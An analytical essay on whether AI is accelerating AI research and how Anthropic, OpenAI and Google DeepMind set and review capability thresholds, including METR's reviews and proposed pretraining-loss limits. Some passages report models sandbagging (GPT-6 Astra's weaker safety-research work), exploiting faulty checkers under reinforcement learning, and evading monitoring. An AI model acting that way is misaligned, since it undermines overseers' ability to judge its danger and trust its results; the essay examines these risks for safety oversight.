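Staff numbers for the same months would show how much hiring contributed, as would the number of experiments per researcher, their size, and the share that led to a change in the next model. If AI is the main cause, useful experiments should have increased most in teams that adopted agents early, even if those teams' staff and chips grew no faster than other teams'.

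These records would still leave the exponents uncertain. Experiments that randomly vary the resources research teams get could narrow them down. Because teams are few and research results are erratic, these experiments could miss a small effect, but they might detect a difference as large as that between a labour exponent of 0.3 and one of 0.7.

### Whether other developers show the same pattern

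The figure of 1.4 for all developers includes Anthropic, so it doesn't show that any other company has sped up. A group's total can grow faster even if no member's growth speeds up, as Todd describes for AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth (excluding Google's Gemini) rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. Similarly, the best score on a capability index can start rising faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly.

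Time horizons, which cover several developers, show little speed-up. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart and about 3.6 months for the new tasks with checkable answers. Growth on the new tasks is only about 1.1 times as fast, and the two task sets differ too much for such a small gap to be evidence of a speed-up.

The strongest sign of a similar change is at OpenAI, where pretraining loss has fallen steeply since February 2026, but capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 testing how well the company monitors its agents, not how fast its models improve.

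## How companies judge danger when tests no longer rule it out

Companies also use evidence about capability to decide whether a model is safe to release or build on. For years the main argument rested on tests that models failed. For example, if any AI able to run a research programme alone could also repair a broken training script, then a model that can't repair the script can't run the programme either. Failing the easier task rules out the dangerous ability without anyone having to test it directly.

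Passing shows much less, because plenty of harmless models can repair scripts too. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the easier test 98% of the time and a harmless one 20%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%. Now suppose that some generations later, harmless models pass 95% of the time. Starting from the same 10%, a pass raises the estimate only to 10.3%. A failure would still be reassuring, but very few models would fail.

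The argument also assumes that the test measures the model's full ability. If a dangerous model failed the original test 30% of the time, because of a poor harness or because it held back, a model that failed would have a 4% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on tasks framed as safety research suggests that holding back is a practical concern.

### Sixteen researchers and Claude Opus 4.6

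Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched safeguards to levels of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress.

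By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold. Anthropic relied on a survey to decide that Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said it could not.

People who use a model every day would probably notice if it could do a junior colleague's whole job, so the survey provided some evidence. But even if 16 people chosen at random from a large staff all say no, up to about 17% of the staff could still think the answer is yes (at 95% confidence). Those people might be the ones who have learned to get the most out of the model. A larger survey would lower that upper limit, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

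In May, METR reviewed the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides objecting to the survey's size and wording, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could fully automate it. This fault is more serious, because even a perfect survey about replacing a junior researcher would not have detected that danger.

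METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. The lack of such reports is also a kind of upper bound on the model's abilities, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

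### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February 2026, and it revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, a company can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

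- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would have without a significant contribution from AI. The baseline also has to cover the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

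Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or nine times the "effective" scale. A doubled pace would bring 81 times the effective scale in a year. If computing power only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Meeting the policy's threshold would therefore take much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

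Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown in progress, because the two effects could go on cancelling out. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold has not been crossed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

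Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone, since less careful rivals could carry on. Anthropic commits to delaying development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards don't yet match theirs. OpenAI's best models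 are about level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic is unlikely to have the clear lead that the first situation requires.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests were saturated. Its argument therefore relied more on the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

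Brinsa reports that the private version put the factor just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The measurements were too imprecise to show whether the factor was above or below the threshold of 2. Even if METR's own figure of 1.97 had a standard error of only 10%, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2.

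METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. A model can help to double the pace of research without being able to cause a catastrophe itself.

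That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra compared METR's estimate of a doubled pace with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November the company amended its prospectus to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

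Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the distinction could affect oversight. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet.

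Companies can measure the rate of AI progress, which has no maximum score and can reveal danger from AI that assists researchers without replacing them. But they need to compare several models to tell a lasting change from a single jump, and by then the faster research is well under way. A doubled pace also doesn't show what any of the models could do if it tried to cause harm.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

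The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

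The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the first level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. DeepMind did not put a number on "substantially", which avoids false precision but leaves more room for argument about whether a model has reached the first level.

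Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress, probably falls between OpenAI's two levels. If an assistant doubles the labour of every researcher, research becomes only 46% faster by Greenblatt's equation, well short of Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's higher level, a fivefold pace, is far above it. The same models could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. The companies also use different baseline periods.

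In 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind still relied largely on tests to put an upper limit on what their models could do. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5 included 20 problems that had each delayed a major internal project by at least a day. DeepMind used RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering tasks, and set an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reached the dangerous level. Problems that once held up a company's own experts stay useful as tests for longer than ordinary exercises, but the supply is limited, and outsiders can't check how the company picked or graded them.

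### Outside reviewers with inside access

An outside reviewer can weigh evidence that isn't in any public test, such as interviews and results from unreleased models. How much reviewers could see and publish varied widely in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their step-by-step reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

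The terms were much tighter in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers can't tell from one case how a company would treat a more damaging review.

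For the November assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR had far more access but couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Brinsa quotes METR as saying readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Deeper access makes this problem worse in one way, because the evidence a company shows only to trusted outsiders is often what it least wants competitors to read.

Anthropic's policy sets better terms for formal reviews than the October review had. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see the risk report with only those redactions that are required by law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they can criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They must also say whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic's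 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, can request such a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

The slow pace of outside review is harder to fix. METR's verdict on the July models appeared 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a company makes about seven months of normal progress in that time, and the reviewers may be judging models the company has already replaced. Evaluators who work inside the company all year could shorten the delay, if they can publish before the company acts on its own judgment.

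### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits that don't require knowing what a model can do. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compressing text, the skill that pretraining loss measures. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross the first until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects some current ways of checking a model's alignment to keep getting worse.

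One advantage of a limit on loss is that developers can measure loss before post-training begins, so they could stop before they had a finished agent. Such a limit also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, but doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that he shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

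First, the loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, such as the 15.5 index points between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov calculated that if the pattern in open models held for the leading companies, a limit that froze the loss would at most halve the speed of progress (with a range from 35% to 75% of the current speed). The slowdown may be even smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else.

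Developers could also game the measure by changing how they organise training or format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). For instance, a company could end pretraining just above the permitted loss and move the remaining text into a later stage that the limit doesn't cover, and the finished model might be just as capable.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (post quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit a faulty checker, so a model trained mostly this way could learn more bad habits for the same gain in capability. How much more dangerous this would be is unknown, but if Kaplan is right, a limit could slow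 progress and still make the resulting models less safe.

Differences between tokenizers also make it hard in practice to use a shared number. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Developers could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text instead of each company's private code. That text would have to stay out of everyone's training data, so a neutral organisation would probably need to hold it and run the test.

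The Rupture Brief reports that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits provides for outside checks. Kaplan, by contrast, supports placing outside evaluators inside companies. He also wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make gaming harder, since a company would have to distort all of them at once. But a test of whether models can evade monitoring also works by setting an upper bound on their ability, so it will stop being reassuring once models start to pass.
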